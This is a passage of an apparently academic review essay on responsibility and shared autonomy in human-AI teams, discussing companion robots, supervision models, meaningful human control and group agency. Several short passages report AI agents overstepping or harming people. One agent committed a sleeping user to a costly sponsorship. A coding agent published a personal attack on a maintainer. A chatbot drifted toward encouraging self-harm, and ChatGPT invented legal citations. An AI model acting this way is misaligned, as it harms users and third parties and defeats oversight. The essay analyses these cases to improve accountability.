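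Parks cites short-term improvements in older adults' mood and a pilot study by Yamazaki and colleagues suggesting that loneliness may rise when a companion robot is taken away. He concludes that a robot could leave an old person lonelier than before. The pilot study is poor evidence for that, because people also become lonelier when a good friend moves away, and this doesn't mean the friendship was isolating them.

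A trial in Tokyo complicates his contrast further. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people aged 65 or over, all living alone, to four weeks with a small talking robot or to no robot. Trained human operators wrote the robot's replies at all hours, and relatives could send messages for it to read aloud. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group on a scale from 20 to 80. That is a real difference, but less than half of the seven points the researchers had assumed when planning the trial. Contact with other people hardly changed, with the groups differing by 0.1 contacts a month from a starting level of about 37, although the confidence interval does not exclude a loss of seven.

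The companion robot had human operators who read and answered each message, but they worked in shifts, so the attention came from a changing set of strangers. Because the control group had no robot, the trial cannot show whether human authorship made any difference. Murayama and Takase note that many participants described experiences like those reported in other studies of fully automated robots.

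Results for more automated companions are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which the half who received an AI care robot became less lonely, less isolated and less depressed than the rest. The review also describes robot studies that found no significant effect. In *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026), five women aged 85 to 90 showed no consistent improvement on psychological scales, but four wanted to keep the robot. These results don't justify a general claim that companion robots isolate people or that they reliably help.

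### Why the two cases cannot isolate the conditions

Even if QT had a clear advantage over companion robots, that would not show that attentiveness and accountability produced it, because the robots also differ in their users, purpose, setting and legal status. A proper test would give similar people the same robot and vary attentiveness and accountability separately. Some people would have an attentive person supervising and others would not, and half of each group would have someone they could hold to account. The Tokyo robot would suit this trial because a language model could write its replies for one group and human operators could write them for another.

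Researchers have run comparisons of roughly this kind. In *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention*, So, Law and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 38 autistic children to watch short dramas with matched content, performed by either robots or humans. Because only the performer varied, the study cannot settle the question about attentive supervision and accountability.

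Parks can rightly reply that he is making a moral argument. He holds that relational harm can occur "even if measurable outcomes, such as loneliness scores, briefly improve". If a company deceives a widow about whether her robot cares for her, it wrongs her even on the days when she feels better, and we don't need a randomised trial to establish that.

If this reply stops better loneliness scores from counting against his view, he cannot use worse scores to support it, yet he does so when he argues that companion robots do harm. He also claims that putting care first will help people build systems that improve human well-being. This is a prediction about outcomes, which the present evidence neither confirms nor refutes.

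### The care prosthesis and the subtraction test

Parks's account of good integration draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can become part of a person's thinking if it is built closely enough into what they do. He proposes that an AI system is ethically sound when it acts as a "care prosthesis", a tool that strengthens a caregiver in any of the four phases without replacing the relationship. He compares it to a prosthetic limb, which is valuable because it restores a person's agency, not because it can walk by itself. His example is a night-vision system that alerts a drowsy safety driver to an unlit cyclist in time for a smooth takeover.

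As a test, he suggests asking whether caring interaction could still occur without the AI, even if it became slower or less precise. If it could not, the technology is "edging towards substitution".

The test fits badly with the prosthesis metaphor. A prosthetic leg matters because its wearer may be unable to walk without it. Similarly, a paralysed man might talk to his daughter through an AI system that turns his eye movements into speech. Without it he cannot speak, and no human skill can replace it. The test seems to count against the device, although it is about as clear a case of a care prosthesis as there is.

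The best defence is that the test concerns care, not speech. Without the device, the daughter could still sit with her father, read his face and respond to him. Care would continue in a poorer form, so the device passes. Parks also says only that a technology that fails the test is "edging towards" substitution, so the test is a warning, not a ban.

But this defence also admits the systems he wants to exclude. If a companion robot were taken away, relatives could still visit, so the robot also passes the subtraction test. Meng and colleagues came close to running this test on real families. Human interaction could continue without Qrobot, and the children's social skills improved more when it was gone. Qrobot therefore passes the test even though it may have been displacing human interaction.

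It is more useful to compare how much human attention the person receives with and without the AI. The paralysed man gets more attention from his daughter with his device. The Tokyo participants had about the same amount of contact with other people either way. Qrobot looks doubtful by this measure. The comparison also covers a case that the subtraction test misses, in which nobody was caring for the person before the robot arrived. The robot has displaced no one in that case, but its presence may make it less likely that anyone will come.

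### The Care-Impact Assessment

Parks wants developers to work through these matters before they release a product, in a Care-Impact Assessment loosely modelled on the assessments that data-protection law requires. They would have to

- map everyone involved, including hidden caregivers;
- trace how the system changes who depends on whom;
- identify the people who will answer for it;
- explain how they will make its goals and trade-offs clear to ordinary users;
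- describe how they will revise or withdraw it if harm emerges.

The most original item is "hidden caregivers", the people whose unseen work a machine relies on. A self-driving car relies on the workers who label its training images and the road crews who maintain the markings its sensors read. For a companion robot, he would include the night-shift worker who labels 10,000 images of smiling old people. He argues that this work substitutes for keeping someone company in person, and that regulators should treat it as part of the robot's safety record.

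Identifying an answerable person in advance would do some good by itself, because a company would have to decide, before anyone is hurt, who explains a braking delay or a blending weight. The review that follows is weaker. Regulators would check whether a system sustains practices of care, but Parks gives no completed example and no standard for failing. A developer could accurately report that a robot will reduce visits from relatives and still sell it.

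### What "only where" establishes

Parks writes that genuine shared autonomy exists "only where" his three elements come together. In logical form:

genuine shared autonomy → capability and attentiveness and accountability

On this view, a team must have all three elements to share autonomy, but having them may not be sufficient. Suppose hospital software sets drug doses accurately, a nurse watches each patient closely, and a manager stands ready to explain and compensate. All three elements are present, but if the nurse has no power to change a dose, it would be strange to say that she and the software share autonomy.

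He could reply that the elements must be "integrated", and that a nurse who notices a problem but can do nothing about it is not integrated. Tronto's phases support this reply, since they require that someone can respond and that the patient's distress can change the care. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the word "integrated", which he never defines. A fuller definition would have to add that the person who notices can change what the system does.

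The elements are necessary only if we accept the relational meaning of autonomy. Suppose the company that made the paralysed man's speech device goes bankrupt. The device still works and his daughter is still attentive, but nobody is left to answer for its errors. On a strict reading, he and the device stopped sharing autonomy the day the company closed, although nothing in his conversations changed. Parks might say that his autonomy has become precarious, because the next fault will leave him silent with no one obliged to help. That seems right, but it suggests that accountability makes shared autonomy secure, which is a weaker claim than saying shared autonomy cannot exist without accountability.

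The diagram accompanying the definition is titled "Emergent agency in human-AI teams", which suggests that capability, attentiveness and accountability combine to produce a new agent, or at least behaviour whose goals belong to no single member. Parks gives no criterion for telling when that has happened, but he does not need one for his argument. He requires every life-affecting action to be answerable to "a flesh-and-blood agent or institution", so people or institutions would have to answer even if the team were an agent too. His best reply is that the title is incidental. He says that what matters is whether AI enlarges or diminishes the practices through which people meet one another's needs, and one can investigate that without deciding whether the team is itself an agent.

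### Co-agency without a single responsible party

Another relational account, *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026), takes the idea of joint agency further. It argues that agency emerges from the relations among people, devices and institutions, and calls this "co-agency". Its main example is Noah, a composite child based on observations from two research projects on sensors in psychotherapy. Noah learned to wash his hands carefully at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and five years later he cannot stop. His therapists see him for 45 minutes a week. A study offers him a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate and gives a gentle impulse when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over.

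In some ways, this example fits the idea of a care prosthesis better than a self-driving car does. The washing has become nearly automatic, and the device might help Noah to choose again. It can also help when no therapist is present. But his family might learn from the wristband which situations upset him and begin to avoid them. The therapists would regard this as reinforcing his fear, though nobody would have intended it. Kropp and Renner treat such shifts as a sign that goals partly form through interaction with the technology. Their description is perceptive, but it does not show that a new agent exists, since people and ordinary tools also produce results that nobody wanted.

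Kropp and Renner differ more sharply from Parks on responsibility. They argue that it arises within the whole network, and that no single party can fully take it on or transparently delegate it. They see the danger that therapists, technicians and relatives may therefore each assume someone else will take responsibility. They also keep one firm asymmetry between people and machines, which is that people, rather than the system itself, authorise the introduction of an AI system.

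Their answer is a set of seven guidelines. Designers should

1. keep systems open to revision;
2. watch for automation spreading from one setting to others;
3. check what changes when, for instance, data move from a research server to a commercial cloud;
4. avoid assuming simple causes behind sensor readings;
5. look for unintended effects such as dependence on the device;
6. take precautions against errors that spread through the network;
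7. examine which human capacities the system supports or restricts.

Under the fifth, therapists must still be able to judge a patient's progress with and without the sensor data, much as pilots practise landing without the autopilot. This improves on the subtraction test because it focuses on whether people have kept a particular skill, which a clinic could check by having therapists assess some patients without the data.

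Kropp and Renner decline to give a definitive answer on how to organise responsibility, and here Parks has the advantage. Suppose the wristband mistakes exercise for stress for a month and Noah gets worse. A network analysis could trace how the sensor, its calibration and the school timetable each contributed, but Noah's mother would still need to know whom to ring. The two accounts are compatible, because many parties can contribute to a harm while one of them agrees beforehand to answer for it. The clinic that authorised the wristband is the obvious candidate, but it could not explain to her what went wrong unless the manufacturer shared the calibration records.

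## The human-direction view: AI as a supervised partner or an instrument

On the human-direction view, Noah's mother should ring the clinic, because its staff put the wristband into use and can take it away. An AI system may do most of a task, but people direct it and answer for what it does. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether those people are working with a junior partner or using a tool.

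### Responsibility follows the supervisor

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, starts from two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a Tesla on autopilot collided with a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla responded that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks both responses can make sense, because the supervisor may be a driver who is watching the road and ready to take over, or a company's engineers, if they monitor the car and keep adjusting its software to suit their own judgement.

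His argument depends on distinguishing levels of agency. The simplest agent pursues a goal by responding to its surroundings. A more advanced one also follows rules, and may be supervised by someone who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of what it did and respond by defending or changing its behavior. Nyholm holds that a self-driving car is a supervised, rule-following agent but not a responsible one. A small child has much the same kind of agency, but across a far wider range of activities.

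Nyholm counts supervised work as a joint activity when the goal is the supervisor's. If a father tells his daughter to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, they are doing it together. If he only watches while she plays with her toys, she is acting on her own. A self-driving car doesn't choose its destination or safety standards, so its driving, like the raking, is a joint activity with the people who supervise it. Suppose an adult takes a child to rob a bank, and the child holds the gun while the adult supervises, ready to give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, and Nyholm thinks that people who "initiate, supervise, and manage" a machine's work are responsible in the same way.

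The machine's unpredictability doesn't excuse these people, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it causes. Nyholm accepts that a real responsibility gap could arise if people lost control of a system and could neither stop nor update it, but his argument covers only systems that people can still control.

### An instrument instead of a partner

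Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that current AI systems are supervised agents and that people are responsible for them, but he denies that the people and the machines act together. Two strangers walking side by side are not going for a walk together. Theories of joint action say this would require a shared intention, but they define shared intention differently. For Margaret Gilbert, the parties must take on obligations to each other, which Köhler thinks an automated car cannot do. John Searle treats shared intention as a basic biological phenomenon, which excludes machines. Michael Bratman's theory leaves more room for them, but a passenger may intend only to use the car to get home, while the car's goal is to reach an address. The car can do its job perfectly well without either of them intending that they drive there together.

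Köhler instead compares AI to a working animal. A police dog can act, but people still use it as an instrument. Its trainer must prepare it for the job, make sure handlers can control it, and tell them about the risks. The handler must not set it on innocent people or use it where the danger to bystanders is too great. A trainer or handler who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog then bites someone. Designers and users of AI have similar duties, and Köhler thinks theirs should be stricter because people control machines more fully than they control dogs. He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a mindless machine if each has a five percent chance of hurting a bystander.

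This lets Köhler distinguish between cases of unpredictability. Nobody can predict a strong chess engine's moves, but they don't hurt anyone. Sending out an armed robot when nobody can predict how it will carry out its task is reckless, so the people who send it are responsible for the result. A well-tested car still carries some small risk after everyone has taken proper care. If that risk leads to a crash, Köhler would call it an accident for which nobody is responsible, as with any other tool.

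That may be the right verdict about blame, but it does not settle who is answerable. Köhler's model is more helpful on the Tempe crash because it draws attention to what a maker owes a user, such as an alert when the car delays braking. This is easy to miss if we ask only who was supervising the car.

### Checking a current agent against Bratman's conditions

So far, the choice between the two models makes little practical difference. Köhler points out that the questions Nyholm asks to find the responsible person are the same ones we would ask about a tool. The choice matters more when an AI system does something nobody asked for. We usually hold a human partner who abandons a joint plan responsible for what follows, but when a tool goes wrong, we look to its maker and user for responsibility.

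Bratman's conditions for a shared intention, as Köhler sets them out, can be illustrated with two people, Anna and Ben, who are painting a house:

1. Anna intends that they paint the house, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both intentions, and through detailed plans that mesh. Their plans mesh if there is some way to carry out both, so they do not mesh if Anna insists on an all-red house and Ben on an all-blue one.
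3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Köhler also considers Scott Shapiro's version for hierarchies, in which one party gives orders and the other intends to fit its plans to them. This doesn't rescue the partnership model, because the two parties must still share the underlying intention.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) draws five conditions from Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity, adding responsiveness and persistence to the three above. We can apply them to a case where a developer has asked a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself, to repair a payment page.

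| Condition | What it requires | How the coding agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared intention | Each intends that they do the task together | Doubtful: it works towards a repaired page, and would do so if an automated script had sent the request |
| Interlocking plans | Each plans to reach the goal partly through what the other does | Met in part if it proposes a plan and leaves some steps to the developer; not met if it chooses steps that the developer never sees |
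| Mutual responsiveness | Each adjusts to the other | Largely met in behaviour: corrections change its work, and its results change what the developer asks for |
| Persistence | Each stays committed for as long as the other does | Met in part: it keeps track of the task over many steps, but may carry on after the developer has changed her mind |
| Common knowledge | Each knows that the other conditions hold, and knows that the other knows | Usually not met: the developer often doesn't know what it will do next |

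The first condition is the hardest to judge. Köhler assumes that an intention is any state with the right causes and effects, and he leaves open whether engineers could build a machine that intends things about "us". Yao asserts that current systems form no such intentions, but cites a 2004 paper, which could not have examined them. Common knowledge is easier to judge because it also depends on the human. If the user is asleep, the user and the machine have no common knowledge of the next step, whatever theory of machine minds we hold.

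### The functional illusion and its legal consequence

Agents behave enough like partners that people treat them as partners, which Yao calls a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. An agent adjusts to feedback, divides a goal into steps and remembers the conversation, so its user trusts it more and checks it less. This is dangerous when the user believes there is a shared plan but the agent is doing something else.

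One of Yao's examples comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

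Yao proposes that courts find the point at which the agent departed from the plan its user authorised, then apply the rules they already use when people work for one another. These rules differ with the kind of interaction. Yao does not argue that the law should treat agents as partners.

- **The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means.** Heyneman's case resembles hiring an independent contractor. Clients who specify only the result are generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability may therefore fall on the company that let the agent agree to payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given it general authority to sign contracts.
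- **The AI advises and a person acts.** In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Professionals must question the advice they receive, so lawyers who ignore clear warnings are mainly at fault. If the software presented invented cases as real ones with no warning, its developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation.
- **The agent drifts away from anything the user asked for.** Drawing on lawsuits against Character Technologies, Yao describes a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm. An employer stops being liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own. Yao argues that the user's liability ends in the same way, and that the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

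When a person controls every step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product law applies. A single incident can also pass through several stages. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected its contribution. The operator had authorised the agent to find bugs and write blog posts, but had not reviewed this post. Courts would therefore classify the harmful step, not the whole incident. They would check the agent's log for a human goal, steps connecting that goal to the harm, permission for the harmful step, and confirmation if that step was risky.

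Yao would require developers to build agents that ask for confirmation before risky actions, show their sources and uncertainty, regularly check that they are still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex can already ask for approval before certain technical operations, but Yao notes that such checks may not cover legally important steps, such as committing the user to a large payment.

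The contractor comparison is weaker than it looks. A human contractor who does damage is normally liable for it, having chosen the method. An AI agent cannot pay, so Yao transfers the liability to a developer who never agreed to the task. Köhler's model places liability on the developer more directly, because a developer who sells an agent that can commit its user to unlimited spending has not left the user in reasonable control. The legal result therefore doesn't depend on treating the agent as even an imitation partner. Bratman's conditions still help identify the step at which things went wrong.

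Nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions, and Yao acknowledges that users may start approving requests out of habit. The companies most likely to be sued also control the logs, so Yao suggests that courts count missing records against them.

### Several people with no shared plan

Both models assume that we can find the right person once we know who did what. De Jong (2019) doubts this in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*. Nyholm proposes asking who is supervising the car, who can stop it, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands how it works. The answers can point to different people. In the Tempe case, for example, Vasquez could stop the car, but Uber's engineers understood it better.

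A privately owned car is a harder case. Its owner decides to go to the supermarket, and the manufacturer's programmers determine how the car gets there. De Jong regards the owner and the programmers as collaborating separately with the same car. They may never have met, and neither takes orders from the other. Several suppliers may also have written parts of the software without working together.

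We can identify all these people and still not know how much to blame each of them. Building on work by John Danaher, de Jong argues that if we divide the blame for a death among many people, the small shares may not add up to blame that matches the harm. We could announce in advance that the manufacturer's senior managers will always take the blame, but then we might blame them for something they could hardly have anticipated.

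This objection is weaker for the Tempe crash than for private cars, because Vasquez and the engineers worked for the same company, which had decided how the driver and the software would work together. The objection is also mainly about blame, not answerability.

### Tracking: whether the system responds to the right reasons

Nyholm and de Jong are concerned with whom to hold responsible for what a machine does. Meaningful human control is a standard for designing systems so that someone can be responsible when harm occurs. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned it into a philosophical theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps cause the outcome, but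 may lack the information, time or mental capacity to make a real decision.

In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include the machines through which people act, which gives them two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

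A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change to match. A system can therefore behave correctly in every case that arises and still fail the condition. One image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can track the reasons of designers or lawmakers as well as those of its operator.

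Uber's software failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is an overwhelming reason to slow down, but the software's response to Herzberg depended on how it labelled her, and the label kept changing. The software tracked Uber's wish to avoid needless hard braking quite well, but this made it less responsive to a far more important reason, the safety of the person in front of the car.

An attentive driver might have made up for this. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the "system" in this theory includes the people and institutions around the machine. If Vasquez had been watching the road, the car and driver together would probably have responded to Herzberg. But the system must respond correctly across a reasonable range of circumstances, and a bored driver is one of the most foreseeable in a long test programme.

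### Tracing: whether someone understood and was responsible

The tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. This person need not be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases involving several people. A pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit systems will let her do her duty. But she cannot inspect everything, so if a hidden fault prevents her from doing her duty, responsibility may trace back to the people who designed or maintained the aircraft.

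In Tempe, this works for the inattention of the driver, Vasquez, but not for the braking delay, which she had not designed. She knew that her job was to watch the road, and her decision to stream a television show resembles the decision to drink. Discussing the same crash, Kozlovski argues that arbitrarily naming the driver or an engineer as the responsible person does not satisfy the tracing condition. Whoever has that role needs the right training, and the system must allow them to act on it.

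The engineers understood the delay, but the danger came from combining it with a lone driver who might be distracted. The public record identifies nobody at Uber who both understood this combination and accepted responsibility for it. So we can trace parts of the crash to particular people, but not the combination that made it likely.

Ordinary judgements of blame follow these conditions only in part. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, describes two experiments in which 780 people read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. In the second experiment, with 520 people, some read about a system that met the tracking and tracing conditions and others about one that did not. Participants blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more when the system failed the conditions, but their blame of the nurse who operated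 it did not differ significantly. The increases were fairly small, accounting for about 2 percent of the remaining variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3 percent for the board. If people judge real cases in this way, bad system design may do little to reduce the blame on the operator.

### When human reasons do not settle the matter

Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons determine what the system should do. These reasons often conflict, but one may clearly outweigh another, as protecting a pedestrian's life outweighs giving passengers a smooth ride. Kozlovski considers a harder problem, in which weighing all the reasons still does not settle which option to choose. Suppose someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin.

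Similar choices can arise with cars. Suppose a car's sensors show a small chance that a shape ahead is a person, and a lorry is following close behind. Careful engineers could disagree about how hard the car should brake, and more facts about the road might not show which of them is right.

Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track, and finds that none solves this problem.

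The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that systems track only good reasons, not whatever motivates the user. But someone choosing between law and the clarinet can have good reasons for either. The proposal might also, awkwardly, require a car to refuse to take a gambler to a casino where he means to spend his child's college fund.

Another proposal sets moral boundaries in advance. For example, the car must stay off people's lawns but need not judge its passenger's choice of destination. This resolves the casino case, but reasons may still not settle a choice within the boundaries.

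Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how close they are to the action. A proximal reason concerns the next moment, such as wanting to steer now, and a distal reason is a broader plan or value, such as getting home safely. The system follows a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. If a driver takes the wheel and then fails to slow for an obstruction, the car takes control back. This rule works well in that case, but it gives no answer when two equally distal values conflict. Giving every reason a numerical score would always produce an answer, but it assumes that a single scale can measure them all, which is in doubt.

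### Deciding in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the person who deploys an agent, whom they call the principal, should make as many of these choices as possible before it acts. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved every message, she would lose the benefit of having an agent, but if she read only summaries, she could miss serious mistakes. One week, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason. Most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have agreed to this pattern, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

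Baum and colleagues would have her write a "normative agenda" for the agent. It states

- what the agent is for;
- what it may and may not do;
- which values and commitments it should weigh, such as her duty to her students;
- when it must stop and ask her.

She then lets the agent work, inspects what it did over a longer period, and revises the agenda. In the student case, she might add that supervision requests take priority over those from journalists. The agent must be able to follow the agenda as a set of reasons that allow exceptions, its records must be readable, and her revisions must take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues say that people should not deploy a high-risk agent until developers can meet these requirements.

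Kozlovski describes Ruth Chang's view that a person facing two options, neither of them better, can commit to one and so gain a new reason to choose it. An agenda gives the principal a place to make and record such commitments, even though it doesn't itself settle what her existing reasons leave undecided. Inspection then reveals choices that she didn't know she had left to the agent. This works better for email than for driving, because an agent can hold a difficult message until she replies, but a car that must act within a second cannot wait for instructions. Engineers would have to settle the case of the lorry beforehand, and someone would have to take responsibility for the decision.

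The principal also takes on what Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability, which means she owes an explanation for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. David Shoemaker has objected that people cannot be answerable for a harm they could not have foreseen, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues adopt Maximilian Kiener's reply that the principal had that opportunity earlier, when she could have taken precautions against harms of that kind. Once she has given her explanation, she may turn out to be justified, excused or blameworthy.

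This partly answers de Jong's objection. The principal and the company that supplied the agent can each owe a complete explanation, so nobody has to divide answerability into shares. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single principal and leave out cases in which several people share oversight, where de Jong's objection is hardest to answer. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create the appearance of control without real control.

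### Where this view parts from Parks's

Suppose a car brakes reliably for pedestrians wherever they cross. Its only passenger is asleep, and an engineer who understands the car's limits has accepted responsibility for how it behaves. The car can meet both the tracking and the tracing conditions even though no human notices a pedestrian stepping into the road. Parks would not consider this genuine shared autonomy, because it lacks human attentiveness.

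Defenders of meaningful human control can say that the engineer's attention came earlier, when she thought about people who cross in the dark and tested the car until it stopped for them. This seems good enough for a pedestrian. At that moment, she needs the same thing as almost anyone else in the road, so the engineer can provide for her without knowing she exists. A car that always stops also serves the pedestrian better than an attentive driver who sometimes reacts too late.

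In the research group, by contrast, a student may need a meeting because she is about to give up her degree, but her email may look like any other request. The professor can put students first in her agenda and explain herself fully at the next inspection, but by then the student may have left. A general rule could have got the student a meeting, but only someone who knew her might have seen from the email that she was in trouble. Parks's demand for human attentiveness is therefore more convincing where people's needs differ in ways that a designer cannot anticipate.

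The two views also differ on accountability. Tracing requires that a suitable person exist, but not that the people harmed can find her or make her reply. An investigator with access to a company's records might trace a braking rule to the engineer who wrote it while the victim's family never learns her name. Baum and colleagues are closer to Parks because they hold that those affected can be entitled to demand an answer. They add that readable records are not enough, and that institutions must also recognise people's right to challenge a decision and give them the means to do so.

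## The group-agency view: the team itself can act and be blamed

If the small shares of blame that worry de Jong add up to less than the harm, perhaps the organisation as a whole is to blame for the rest. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this idea in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry. But the legal process focused on finding a guilty individual, and nobody was held legally responsible on a scale that matched the deaths.

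Blaming the company would close this gap, but List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, points out that this alone doesn't make the company blameworthy. If people are hurt when an unforeseeable surge of pedestrians turns into a stampede, and nobody has acted wrongly, then no one is to blame, including the crowd. So List has to show that a company is a different kind of thing from a crowd.

### When a group is an agent

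List uses one definition for people, animals, machines and organisations. An agent

- represents how things are;
- has goals, or represents how it would like things to be;
- acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in the light of what it represents.

This account is less demanding than Chai and Railton's, which also involves planning and learning. Even a thermostat can count as an agent, which List accepts because he thinks agents range from very basic to extremely complex.

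List appeals to social science to show that a company's goals are real. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as an agent that pursues profit. List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it has them. The crowd fails this test because ascribing goals to it would explain nothing. Workers on strike also fail, even if they share an intention in Bratman's sense, because their individual beliefs and goals explain what they do together. Whether a particular human-AI team passes is partly an empirical question, which behavioural and causal tests can help to settle.

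### When a group is fit to be blamed

Most agents are never to blame for anything. List adds three conditions for responsibility, which he treats as individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. **Moral agency.** The agent can judge what is right or wrong and let those judgements guide it.
2. **Information.** It has what it needs to make such judgements, or can reasonably get it.
3. **Free choice.** It has enough freedom and control to choose between its options.

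A cat has goals but fails the first condition. A company can meet that condition through its procedures, such as an ethics committee whose rulings bind the managers. Pettit calls such a group "conversable", because outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons in reply.

Under the moral agency condition, a company so badly run that it has no way of considering safety may not be a moral agent, which would put the worst companies beyond blame. List would therefore make fitness for responsibility a condition of the licence to operate. If the ferry company fell short, he says, regulators should never have let it run a ferry. Uber's test programme, which had no safety division or safety manager, might also have struggled to get such a licence. This is a sensible way to prevent the problem, but if regulators wrongly license an unfit company and it kills someone, List's conditions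 still imply that the company is not to blame and that only the people who ran, designed or authorised it could be.

### A loan that most of the panel would refuse

List and Pettit's main argument that a group can have a mind of its own comes from the mathematics of voting. Suppose a bank lets a panel of two loan officers, Priya and Tom, and an AI system decide on small loans. The panel approves a loan only if the applicant has sufficient income and genuine documents. The members disagree on one application.

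| Member | Is the income sufficient? | Are the documents genuine? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | No | Yes | No |
| AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three panel members would refuse the loan, but a majority accepts that the income is sufficient, and a majority accepts that the documents are genuine. If the panel adopted the majority view on all three questions, it would contradict its own lending rule.

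The bank can prevent this by choosing what the members vote on. If they vote only on the loan, the panel refuses it by two votes to one. If they vote on the two premises and let the answer follow, the panel approves it. Voting on the premises lets the panel explain its decision. A panel that voted directly on the loan could not give a refused applicant a good answer if she asked which condition she had failed, because for each condition, most members think she met it.

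Voting on premises doesn't always favour the applicant. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three would therefore grant the retrial, but each ground loses by two votes to one, so the court would deny it if the judges voted on the premises.

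A group can even reach a judgement that no member holds. In List's version of a well-known legal example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if he did a certain act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each of three judges rejects a different condition, so all three think he is not liable. But two of the three accept each condition, so the court finds him liable. More generally, any democratically organised group that follows the majority on each of several logically connected questions risks inconsistency.

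### What kind of emergence this is

A clerk with the full record of votes and the voting rule could always work out the loan panel's decision, but could not do so from the members' views on the loan alone. If Tom had accepted the income and doubted the documents, as Priya did, the three views on the loan would still be no, no and yes, but the panel would now reject the documents by two votes to one and refuse the loan. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) calls this kind of dependence "holistic", meaning that the group's judgement on one question depends on what its members think about all the connected questions.

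The AI system has no special part in this, because the result would have been the same if a third loan officer had cast the same votes. The panel also forms only a judgement of its own, not a goal, since the bank decided what the panel was for. Emergent agency in the fuller sense would require the panel to pursue something that we could not infer from any member's goals, and a voting rule is not evidence of that.

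### Who is to blame for the loan

Suppose Tom was right that the borrower's income was too low, and she loses her home. Neither officer wanted to approve the loan. If people are to blame only for outcomes they supported, the AI system is the only remaining candidate for blame.

Yet each officer could have stopped the loan. The votes on the income and the documents were both two to one, with Priya in the majority on the income and Tom in the majority on the documents. Priya could have blocked the loan by voting that the income was too low, but she believed it was sufficient, and it would be odd to blame her for an honest answer. She may be to blame for reading the figures carelessly, but that is a smaller fault than ruining someone.

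List holds that individuals can share responsibility for a group's actions if they carry out its decisions, authorise them, or design the group. Whoever at the bank chose the voting rule is responsible as a designer, and could deserve most of the blame. The example therefore shows that we cannot reduce the panel's judgement to its members' judgements on the same question, but it doesn't show that the panel deserves any blame beyond what individuals deserve. List claims only that the blame due to individuals may not match the harm.

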